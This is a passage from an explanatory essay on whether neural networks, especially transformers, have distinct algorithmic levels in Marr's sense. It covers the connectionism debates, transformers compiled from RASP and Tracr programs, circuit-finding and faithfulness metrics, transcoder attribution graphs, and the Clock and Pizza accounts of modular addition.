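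The computer scientist David Touretzky, in a commentary published with Smolensky's article, asked how much such inexactness matters. A thermostat follows the rule "if the temperature is below the set point, turn the furnace on; otherwise, turn it off". Its switch may bounce as it closes, making the furnace flicker for a few milliseconds. The rule doesn't predict the flicker, but few people would call it a bad theory of the thermostat. Touretzky wanted evidence that the departures from symbolic rules in language were more important than a bouncing switch, and he thought connectionists didn't have it yet. Smolensky replied that one should write equations for the bouncing and derive from them how well the rule works and when it fails, for example if the temperature changes too fast for the thermostat to keep up. That is a good plan, but it doesn't settle how large the departures are in any real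 mind or network.

### If symbols are approximate, do they exist?

The philosopher Stephen Stich (1988) argued in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that Smolensky's view had a more radical consequence: if precise laws exist only below the level of concepts, then symbolic theories are false, and the symbols they describe probably don't exist.

He compared symbols to caloric, a fluid that scientists once believed caused heat. The theory of caloric made good predictions for many years, but scientists stopped believing in the fluid when they came to explain heat by the motion of molecules. A better theory doesn't always get rid of the old theory's objects. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed that the planets don't exist. Stich knew of no general rule for telling these cases apart. He suggested looking for something in the new theory that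 could be the old object, and he admitted that this requires judgement.

He didn't think networks contained anything like a symbol. In a symbolic system, a person who stops believing a sentence might just add "not" to it. When someone retrains a network to give the opposite answer to a question, weights change all over the network, and usually no identifiable group of units stands for the sentence both before and after the retraining.

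Smolensky agreed that symbolic theories are strictly false if his own view is right, but he thought Stich had drawn the wrong lesson from the history of heat. Thermodynamics, the large-scale theory of heat, survived the loss of caloric, and the theory of molecules explained why the laws of thermodynamics work and made them more precise. Symbols could likewise turn out to be less solid than people had thought and still belong in good explanations. He proposed that if a lower-level theory implies that a higher-level one is approximately right in certain circumstances, we can use the higher-level one to explain what happens there. This answer is sensible, but it leaves open how rough an approximation can get before we should stop believing in the objects it describes. Daniel Dennett later took up that problem with his idea of "real patterns".

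### Which arguments apply to transformers?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's first complaint applies less to transformers than to the networks they had in mind. A transformer doesn't need a separate node for every thought. It starts with a vector for each token, so the vectors for "John", "loves" and "Mary" are available whether the sentence is "John loves Mary" or "Mary loves John". Attention can then combine information from particular positions, so a model can keep track of who loves whom even when the sentence also mentions Bill and Sally. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, since a transformer with random weights has the same architecture and isn't systematic at all. A full explanation therefore also has to include what training put in the weights.

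The 100-step limit came from the speed of neurons, so it doesn't apply to chips, which are far faster. A transformer has a different limit, because each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. If a model with 100 layers started at 1,000,000 and added one in each layer, it would only reach 1,000,100 in one pass. It can get further by writing out intermediate results and reading them in later passes. Chater and Oaksford's general argument therefore still holds, because facts about the machine rule out some algorithms.

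Smolensky's idea that concepts are patterns over many units still fits language models well, since their single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. His picture of a network gradually settling on an answer doesn't fit a standard transformer, which goes through its layers once and stops. Stich's claim that networks contain nothing like symbols now looks too strong. The Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit that gets from Dallas to Austin includes an intermediate step for Texas, so at least some concepts seem to have identifiable representations. These may still be approximate and vary with context, as Smolensky expected.

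The compiler argument still applies almost unchanged. Researchers have compiled a few transformers from short programs, but other transformers get their weights from training, which adjusts them to reduce errors rather than translating a program into them. An exact higher-level description may exist for some tasks, but researchers have to look for it in each case.

The comparison with physics only partly fits transformers. Rumelhart and McClelland had to guess what network the mind might be, whereas anyone with a transformer's weights already has the lower-level theory. However, the derivation that Smolensky asked for is usually missing. Physicists can calculate in advance how large an error Newtonian mechanics will make for an object of a given mass and speed, but researchers who have found a circuit in a language model mostly have to run the model on more inputs and see where the circuit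 goes wrong.

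## Can one system have two algorithmic levels?

Rumelhart and McClelland's compiler argument showed only that a network might lack an exact higher-level description. Ordinary computer programs usually have one, and many have several.

A simple way to sort a list of different numbers is to count, for each number, how many numbers in the list are smaller. That count is the number's position in the sorted list, with positions starting from zero. In the list 30, 10, 20, two numbers are smaller than 30, none is smaller than 10 and one is smaller than 20, so the sorted list is 10, 20, 30. A programmer could write this method in C as two nested loops that compare every number with every other and keep a tally. A compiler then translates the C code into machine code, which consists of very small instructions such as "copy this value from memory" or "jump to another instruction if the last result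 was negative".

The method, the C source code and the machine code are all exact, and all are algorithms by the usual definitions. The C code implements the method and specifies which number to start with, which the method leaves open. The machine code implements the C code and also specifies which of the processor's storage slots holds the tally. The C code is therefore an implementation relative to the method and an algorithm relative to the machine code. Marr's cash register has only one procedure between addition and the gears, which makes it easy to think of the algorithm as a fixed layer.

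### How many levels are there?

Several people thought Marr's scheme had too few levels. Pylyshyn argued in *Computation and Cognition* (1984) that a theory of a mental algorithm must also specify the basic operations the mind provides, which he called its functional architecture. Otherwise we can't tell whether two systems go through the same steps, because comparing two numbers may take one step on one machine and five on another. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Allen Newell described a longer series of levels, from physical devices through circuits and logic to programs, with the system's knowledge and goals at the top. The psychologist John Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), put an implementation level between the algorithm and the biology of the brain, so his "implementation" isn't the same as Marr's.

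The sorting program's architecture is the processor's instruction set. A transformer's architecture would presumably be attention and the MLPs, and the learned procedure would be an algorithm that runs on them. The weights are harder to classify. Pylyshyn counted as architecture whatever stays the same when a person's beliefs and goals change. A transformer's weights stay the same while it answers questions, which suggests that they belong to the architecture, but they also contain much of the model's knowledge, which makes them seem more like a program.

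The philosopher Christopher Peacocke (1986) proposed a "level 1.5", between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, for the information that a procedure draws on. The sorting method draws on the fact that a number's place equals the count of smaller numbers, and so does a program that goes through the list backwards. Mergesort draws on a different fact, that two sorted lists can be combined by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. A level 1.5 description is more specific than "it sorts" but doesn't give the steps. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas is close to a level 1.5 description, since it identifies what information the model uses but explains little about how the model looks up a capital.

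William Lycan, in *Consciousness* (1987), doubted that any fixed number of levels was right. He criticized "Two-Levelism", his name for the idea that there is one level of function and one of hardware. A programmer treats the processor's subtraction circuit as hardware, but the engineer who designs the circuit treats subtraction as the function and the logic gates as the hardware. For someone who builds gates out of transistors, the gate's operation is the function and the transistors are the hardware.

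Philosophers who study mechanisms, such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel, make a similar point about parts. The subtraction circuit is part of a machine that sorts, but it is also a mechanism with parts of its own. Source code and machine code are related somewhat differently, because both describe the whole run of the program, while the circuit is only a part of the processor.

Bechtel and Shagrir therefore distinguish levels of organization, where a whole is above its parts, from Marr's levels, which they take to be different kinds of analysis of one mechanism. For example, asking Marr's three questions about a sorting machine doesn't divide the machine into layers.

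We can also ask Marr's questions again about a smaller part of the system, as Ron McClamrock pointed out in 1991. The subtraction circuit computes a difference, does so by borrowing from one digit to the next, and consists of gates. So I see no conflict between treating Marr's levels as questions and treating implementation as a relation. If a system has two algorithmic levels, the question "by what procedure?" has two correct answers.

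Finding two algorithmic levels in one system could mean little, since we can split almost any step into smaller ones. It means more if the lower level has a method of its own that we could replace without changing the upper one, as happens when we compile the same C code for a different processor. To see whether a transformer can have two levels in this sense, we can start with one whose program we already know.

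### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. A RASP variable has one value for each position in the text. Some operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. The others, "select" and "aggregate", work as a pair to do the job of an attention head. For each position, "select" marks which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages the values found there. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

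Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that produces the weights too. One of their examples calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the first line's values at the marked positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

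In the compiled transformer, the vector at each position has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. An MLP carries out the first line. In simplified form, it needs only one neuron, whose row in W₁ has a 1 at the entry for "x" and zeros elsewhere. The neuron's activation is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and W₂ adds it to the entry for is_x.

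An attention head carries out the other two lines. Its query and key weights give a score of 100 to every position that the program selects and 0 to the rest. A special token at the start of the text gets 50, so that it receives attention only if the program selects nothing else. At the "c", the scores are:

| Token | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

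Attention turns scores into shares using exponentials, so a gap of 50 between two scores makes one share about 5 × 10²¹ times as large as the other. The first "x", the "a" and the "c" each get a share of 1/3, to more than twenty decimal places. The value weights copy is_x into frac_prevs, and the result is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. The head's error is far smaller than the computer's ordinary rounding errors.

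Tracr can also compile the sorting method, which takes four lines of RASP. The program contains a step that counts the smaller numbers, but an attention head can only average. The compiled head therefore looks at the start token and at the w smaller numbers, and averages a 1 from the start token with a 0 from each of the others. This gives

x = 1/(1 + w),

and the next MLP recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. For the number 30 in the earlier list, the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP turns that into 2. A second attention head then moves 30 to place 2.

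This network has two algorithmic levels. At the upper level, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each number and uses that count to move the number to its place. At the lower level, it gets each count by taking an average and inverting it, a step that isn't in the RASP program. Weiss and colleagues give another way to count, which uses two heads and no start token. Using it would change the weights but not the program's four lines.

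The levels also explain different failures, which was Marr's reason for thinking that evidence could distinguish algorithms. If the list contains 10 twice, both copies have the same count and are assigned the same position. This fault is in the method, so it would occur on any machine. If the list is longer than the maximum length set at compilation, the network fails even though the method would still work.

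### Programs inside larger models

Researchers have since compiled much larger programs. In *Loom* (2026), Mehmet Kerem Turkcan set the weights of an eight-layer transformer so that each forward pass carries out one machine instruction. A compiler translates C code into these instructions, and Turkcan's demonstrations include bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. The weights are the same for every program because the instructions are in the network's input array, so the comparison between a forward pass and an interpreter is literally true here. The tensor arithmetic has small errors, but the last layer resets any stored value within 0.1 of 1 or −1 to exactly 1 or −1. This stops the errors from building up, so the machine code can run exactly.

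The upper level can itself be a neural network. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, trained a small model that writes children's stories one character at a time, then compiled it into 40 layers added to a larger language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They had restricted the small model during training so that each hidden neuron outputs 1 if a whole-number sum z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons in the larger model can reproduce this exactly:

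ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

With a threshold of 5, a sum of 7 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0. In test runs of 300 characters, the combined model produced exactly the same text as the small model alone.

The small model's tensor description is the algorithm here, and the larger model's tensor operations implement it. Chawla and Dhiman compare their system with QwenPU, in which a language model's weights contain a processor that runs a small language model as a C program. QwenPU needs about 25,000 tokens of the larger model for each character of the story, while their system needs one. In QwenPU, tensor operations run machine code that runs the tensor operations of another network, so it would be hard to assign matrix multiplication to a single level.

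Whether a compiled program runs exactly can depend on the number format. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added arithmetic circuits to two existing language models without any training. When the circuits used 16-bit numbers, one model solved 99.17% of 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers and the other solved 100%. With 32-bit numbers, both solved 100%. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples instead gave accuracies of 42.2% and 61.7%.

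Language models can now also write a neural network's weights, which Takehi and colleagues call weight-space programming. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that models writing small game-playing networks appear to design a rule-based strategy first, then choose weights that make the units act as on/off switches. The models' design notes describe what each unit is for, so these networks also come with a higher-level description of how they work.

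### Does training find the same programs?

Compiled networks prove that a transformer can have two exact algorithmic levels. But someone chose the higher level before the weights existed, so these networks aren't evidence that training produces others like them.

Weiss and colleagues tested this by training transformers on eight tasks for which they had RASP programs, using the number of layers and heads that each program needed. The best network for each task got at least 96% of the answers right, but its attention fully matched the program's on only one task. Their sorting program needs two layers, but networks with one layer did about as well. These apparently counted how often each possible token occurred and worked out which token belonged in each place. If a text contains one "a" and two "b"s, for example, "a" goes in place 0 and "b" in places 1 and 2. This is a different algorithm,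 bucket sort, which works well when there are few possible tokens. When Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to match the program's attention, the networks learned similar patterns and still sorted accurately, so the architecture could implement the original program even though ordinary training had found a different one.

Even a little training can change how a compiled network represents information. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their sorting network use shorter vectors by training one added matrix and keeping all the other weights fixed. They penalized the network whenever a layer's output differed from the original. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its internal vectors were noticeably different. The original had a separate entry for each possible place, while the compressed version seemed to store the place as a single number. The sorting algorithm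 may still be the same, but by Marr's standards the representation has changed, and the compiler's labels no longer describe the network correctly.

Training can come much closer to an exact program if the data contain the program's individual steps. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos describes training a transformer to carry out a single machine instruction. The instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. Any program that fits in memory can be written with this instruction alone. The training examples showed the memory before and after one instruction. The network carried out about 3,700 new single steps without an error. It also ran programs it had never seen in full, such as division and square roots, and got more than 99.5% of about 800 runs right. Nearly all the errors came from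 miscopying a number that should have stayed the same.

This network has something very close to two exact levels, and its weights were learned in training. But Papailiopoulos chose the upper level in advance and used it to generate every example. A language model learns mostly from text, which contains many correct sums but rarely shows every step of the calculation, so training can reward any procedure that gets the right answer.

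## How are circuits found, and how far do they depart from the network?

To work out which procedure a language model has learned, researchers have to study the trained network, usually by looking for a circuit.

### From a task to a circuit

Researchers start with a task that has a clear right answer, and with two sets of texts that differ only in what the task depends on. In the most studied example, a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The contrasting texts have the same wording but use three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", so neither Gary nor Nora is clearly right.

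Researchers then use activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on a contrasting text. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrinks a lot, that component probably carried information the task needs. Path patching refines this by making the replacement only along the path to one later component, which helps show where the information goes. Researchers work backwards from the output in this way and keep the components that matter.

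Programs now do much of this work. One, ACDC, patches each connection in turn, starting from the output, and removes the connection if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. This takes a separate forward pass for every connection it tests. Barez and colleagues describe a much faster method, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates depend on effects being roughly linear, so they can be wrong when components interact.

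To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. They often replace each outside component's output with its average over the contrasting texts, because later components may rely on its typical value and setting it to zero would disrupt them. The average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which name.

The usual score compares logits, which are the numbers a model gives to possible next tokens before the final normalization turns them into probabilities:

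faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − circuit's logit for "John") / (full model's logit for "Mary" − full model's logit for "John")

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 16 and "John" a logit of 12, and the circuit gives them 11 and 8. The differences are 4 and 3, so the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. This is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, not how often it is right. The circuit still gives the right name the higher probability, but by a smaller ratio. "Mary" is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as "John" in the circuit, and e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely in the full model.

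### The circuit for indirect objects

The example with Mary and John comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. According to their account, the heads carry out a simple procedure: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. On the example text, the main heads work as follows:

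- Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", find the first "John" and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the text, where it keeps the next group of heads from attending to "John".
- Name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two other kinds of head together detect the repeated name by a different route. Two "negative" name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers mostly take over only when researchers remove the regular ones.

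Some of these details go beyond the three-step procedure. The heads could have passed on the name "John" or its position in the text. Experiments that varied the two separately showed that both matter, but position matters more. A programmer would call a position used this way a pointer. Marr would have put this detail at the algorithmic level because it concerns how the model represents the repeated name.

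GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the task was 3.56, and the circuit's average differed from this by 0.46, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. But Wang and colleagues didn't ablate any MLPs in this test, so the 87% is for 26 heads together with all of the model's MLPs. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Their account doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

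The score also doesn't reveal backup heads. Removing all the regular name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two would still behave alike. They did when the heads were a random selection or a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference of 3.56.

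The model's errors are better evidence for the procedure. If both names occur twice, dropping the duplicates leaves no name to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The procedure predicts that a second mention of Mary will make the task harder, but it doesn't explain why the model still ranked the right name higher in 77% of cases.

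### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways and got very different scores. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This was surprising because Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit in terms of connections. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with those from another text instead of an average, and when they ablated components outside the circuit at every position in the text.

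Averaging over texts can also hide errors. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two texts are 4 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100%, although it is 50% on one text and 200% on the other. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the choice between these two methods also made a substantial difference for the real circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual texts. A few texts gave scores of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero.

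Such extremes occur in overall scores as well as in scores for single texts. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports overall scores of 348% and 7% for circuits that process ambiguous sentences. It is therefore misleading to read a faithfulness of 87% as the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit explains.

Even when a network is compiled from a known program, two tests can disagree about whether a connection belongs to the circuit. Miller and colleagues found this in the Tracr network that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its attention head needs the position of each token, which one connection supplies. If researchers set that connection's value to zero, the head fails, so the connection seems to be part of the circuit. If they instead replace the value with the one from another text, nothing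 changes, because the positions are the same in every text, and the connection seems irrelevant.

Both answers are reasonable because the tests measure different things. Ablating with zeros requires the circuit to include whatever keeps track of positions, which the other test doesn't require. Similarly, a circuit for indirect objects may or may not include the part that determines that a name should come next, depending on the test. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of texts doesn't define a best circuit until researchers also choose an ablation method and a score.

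### When circuits differ but the mechanism doesn't

Even with a fixed method, a search can return many different circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models, openly available language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In this task, the text contains a random sequence of words, such as A B C D, and later repeats A B C, after which the model should predict D. They used four sets of words, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth set that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

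In the largest model, two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 39%. Most of the variation therefore came from the search itself, so the low overlap is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

Further tests also pointed to a single mechanism. Connections that ACDC found for only one set of words helped with the other sets 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In the four larger models, the connections ACDC found for at least three of the five sets were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved activations from a text with rare words into one with common words, or the other way round, these models predicted the word that fitted the text the activations came from at least 94%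 of the time.

To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their method detected that these networks used different components for the two rules. The researchers didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so rare and common words might still differ in those respects.

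If a network has several routes for the same information, that would explain why ACDC finds many circuits. When either of two connections is enough for a task, ACDC can remove the one it tests first, but then it has to keep the other. Small differences between texts can change which one it removes. The resulting circuits have different parts but may still describe the same procedure.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a scoring practice makes such lists look more complete than they are. Many researchers choose particular connections for a circuit but keep every outgoing connection of its components when they test it. In the largest model, keeping the extra connections raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets of words by 85 percentage points.

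The algorithm may also be more stable across training and model size than the parts that carry it out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the algorithm stayed relatively consistent while the heads implementing it changed.

### Circuits made of features

Attention heads, MLPs and many single neurons each do many unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews a common explanation, called superposition. On this view, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions partly overlap.

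For example, two neurons can represent three features if the directions are evenly spaced: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, then applies ReLU. If only A is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the results after ReLU are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These results still show which features are present, but at half the correct strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

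Researchers try to undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very long list. They then name the features by looking at texts that activate them. A transcoder uses features in a similar way, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built "replacement models" for two of Anthropic's language models by replacing all the MLPs with transcoders whose features could each contribute to several later layers. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test texts. This test was fairly demanding because they left out texts on which the original was more than 80% confident. The replacement's average error in reproducing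 the MLPs' outputs was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features.

To study a single text, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. If an MLP produces 10 and the features add up to 8, the error term is 2. They also fix the attention shares at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that text, but the error terms are unexplained.

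They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to later features and to the output. A feature with an activation of 2 contributes 1.2 to a later feature if the connection between them has a weight of 0.6. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and these lead to "DAG". When the researchers suppressed one word's features in the original model, the features for its letter weakened, as the graph predicts.

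A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short text, so a program removes the less important parts. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The graphs show what information attention moves between positions, but not why the model attends to those positions. The word "National" hardly matters in the graph for "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word mainly influences attention.

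Anthropic's researchers compared the graphs with experiments on the original model, because the replacement model might work differently. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature, so the graphs are a good guide to which experiments to try. When the researchers changed activations in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They felt that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, groups at several other organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method.

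Researchers can also introduce errors when they name features. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan", including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The label is reasonable for that text but would be misleading elsewhere. A faithfulness score can't reveal a misleading label, because it depends on which components researchers keep, whatever they call them. As Hu and colleagues point out, an ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

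These errors have different remedies. Adding components to a circuit makes it omit less but also makes it harder to understand. Training a transcoder with more features usually reduces its reconstruction error. Scoring each text separately reveals failures that an average hides. To correct a label, researchers have to test the component on texts where that label and a rival label predict different results.

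### Attempts to close the gap

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest networks, fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so these models don't seem to have backups as effective as the ones in GPT-2 small.

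Even single weights can be understandable in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of these models' nonzero weights, but not for the weights of ordinary models.

Sparse models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and training them takes much more computing power. Barez and colleagues add that it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model may also do a task differently from the model people use. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained a sparse model together with an existing ordinary one, and added linear maps that translate between their activations. Text prediction still works well when some layers come from one model and some from the other. Researchers can thus use the sparse model to study the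 ordinary one, although the translation can introduce errors.

Parameter decomposition starts from an existing network and splits up its weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the aim as finding components that add up to the original weights, with only some of them needed for any given input. A simple example is

W = [3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1],

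where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The [2 2; 2 2] component responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the other responds only to their difference. For the input (4, 4), W gives (16, 16), all of it from the component for the sum, so we can remove the other without changing anything. For (4, −4), W gives (8, −8), and only the component for the difference is needed.

The components add up to the original weights, so there is no missing piece like a transcoder's error term. But for an input such as (5, 3), the sum component contributes (16, 16) and the difference component contributes (2, −2), for a total of (18, 14). Leaving out the smaller contribution makes the description shorter but no longer exact. We could also split W in many other ways, such as into its two columns, so a decomposition can add up to W and still be the wrong one. The newest version of the method therefore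 searches for the ablations most likely to expose a bad split.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers applied this version to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. It split about 28 million of those parameters into 38,912 components, each about as simple as the two in the example. Models with public collections of sparse-autoencoder features are roughly ten to a thousand times larger than the largest models decomposed so far.

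Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the components that process chosen inputs and put everything else into one large remainder. Extracting the part of a four-layer transformer that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, took about 7% of the computation the full decomposition used. In a 12-layer model, they used the components to delete or change text sequences the model had memorized, with negligible effects on how it handled other inputs.

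## When analysts describe modular addition differently, have they found different algorithms?

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face. When the count reaches a fixed number n, called the modulus, it starts again from zero. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 (mod 12). If n is 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them, whereas they can test a circuit in a language model on only a tiny share of possible texts. Mathematicians also know modular addition thoroughly, so researchers don't have to guess which procedures might do the task, as they usually do with language models. A network with a single layer can learn it.

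Small networks trained on modular addition also tend to memorize their training examples first and get other sums right only much later, which researchers call grokking. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have shown most fully in this setting that they can follow a mechanism as it forms, before it changes the network's answers. But researchers still disagree about how many algorithms these networks learn.

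### Adding angles or averaging points

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of one algorithm for modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. For n = 12, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270.

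The Clock adds the angles. The sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 2 is at 60 degrees. A network doesn't store the angles themselves, though. It stores each point's coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and adding angles in this form requires multiplication:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The coordinates are (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0, −1) for 9. The formulas give 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and 0 + 0.87 = 0.87, which are the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees.

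The Pizza averages the two points instead, so it doesn't need to multiply one input by the other. The average of 5 and 9 is (−0.43, −0.25), a point inside the circle in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is again 60. Doubling also works for pairs such as 1 + 1, whose average is at 30 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre from 210. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this line through the centre. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name.

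ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons can produce an absolute value. In a simple version that Zhong and colleagues give, the network turns the average (x, y) into

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2.

For 5 and 9, the results are 0.18 and 0.35, which give a point at about 63 degrees. The closest number is still 2, at 60 degrees.

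The last step in both accounts is to give every possible answer a score. If A, B and C are the angles of the two inputs and a candidate answer, the scores are

Clock: cos(A + B − C)

Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

For 5 and 9, which are 120 degrees apart, the Pizza's extra factor is 0.5. This halves every score, but 2 still has the highest score. When the inputs are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the factor is zero and so are all the scores. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

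Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. The frequency is how many times the numbers go round the circle. For n = 11, the inputs 0 and 5 are 164 degrees apart at frequency 1, and the Pizza's factor is only 0.14. At frequency 2 they are 33 degrees apart, and the factor is 0.96.

The Clock also needs several frequencies, but for a different reason. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 1 with n = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2. Other networks use other frequencies, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice to the random initial weights.

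### The evidence for each account

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the questions for n = 113. In its table of number vectors, they found sines and cosines of the five frequencies, and in its MLP, they found the combinations from the angle formulas. A weighted sum of five Clock scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts that the Clock account leaves out were making the network slightly worse.

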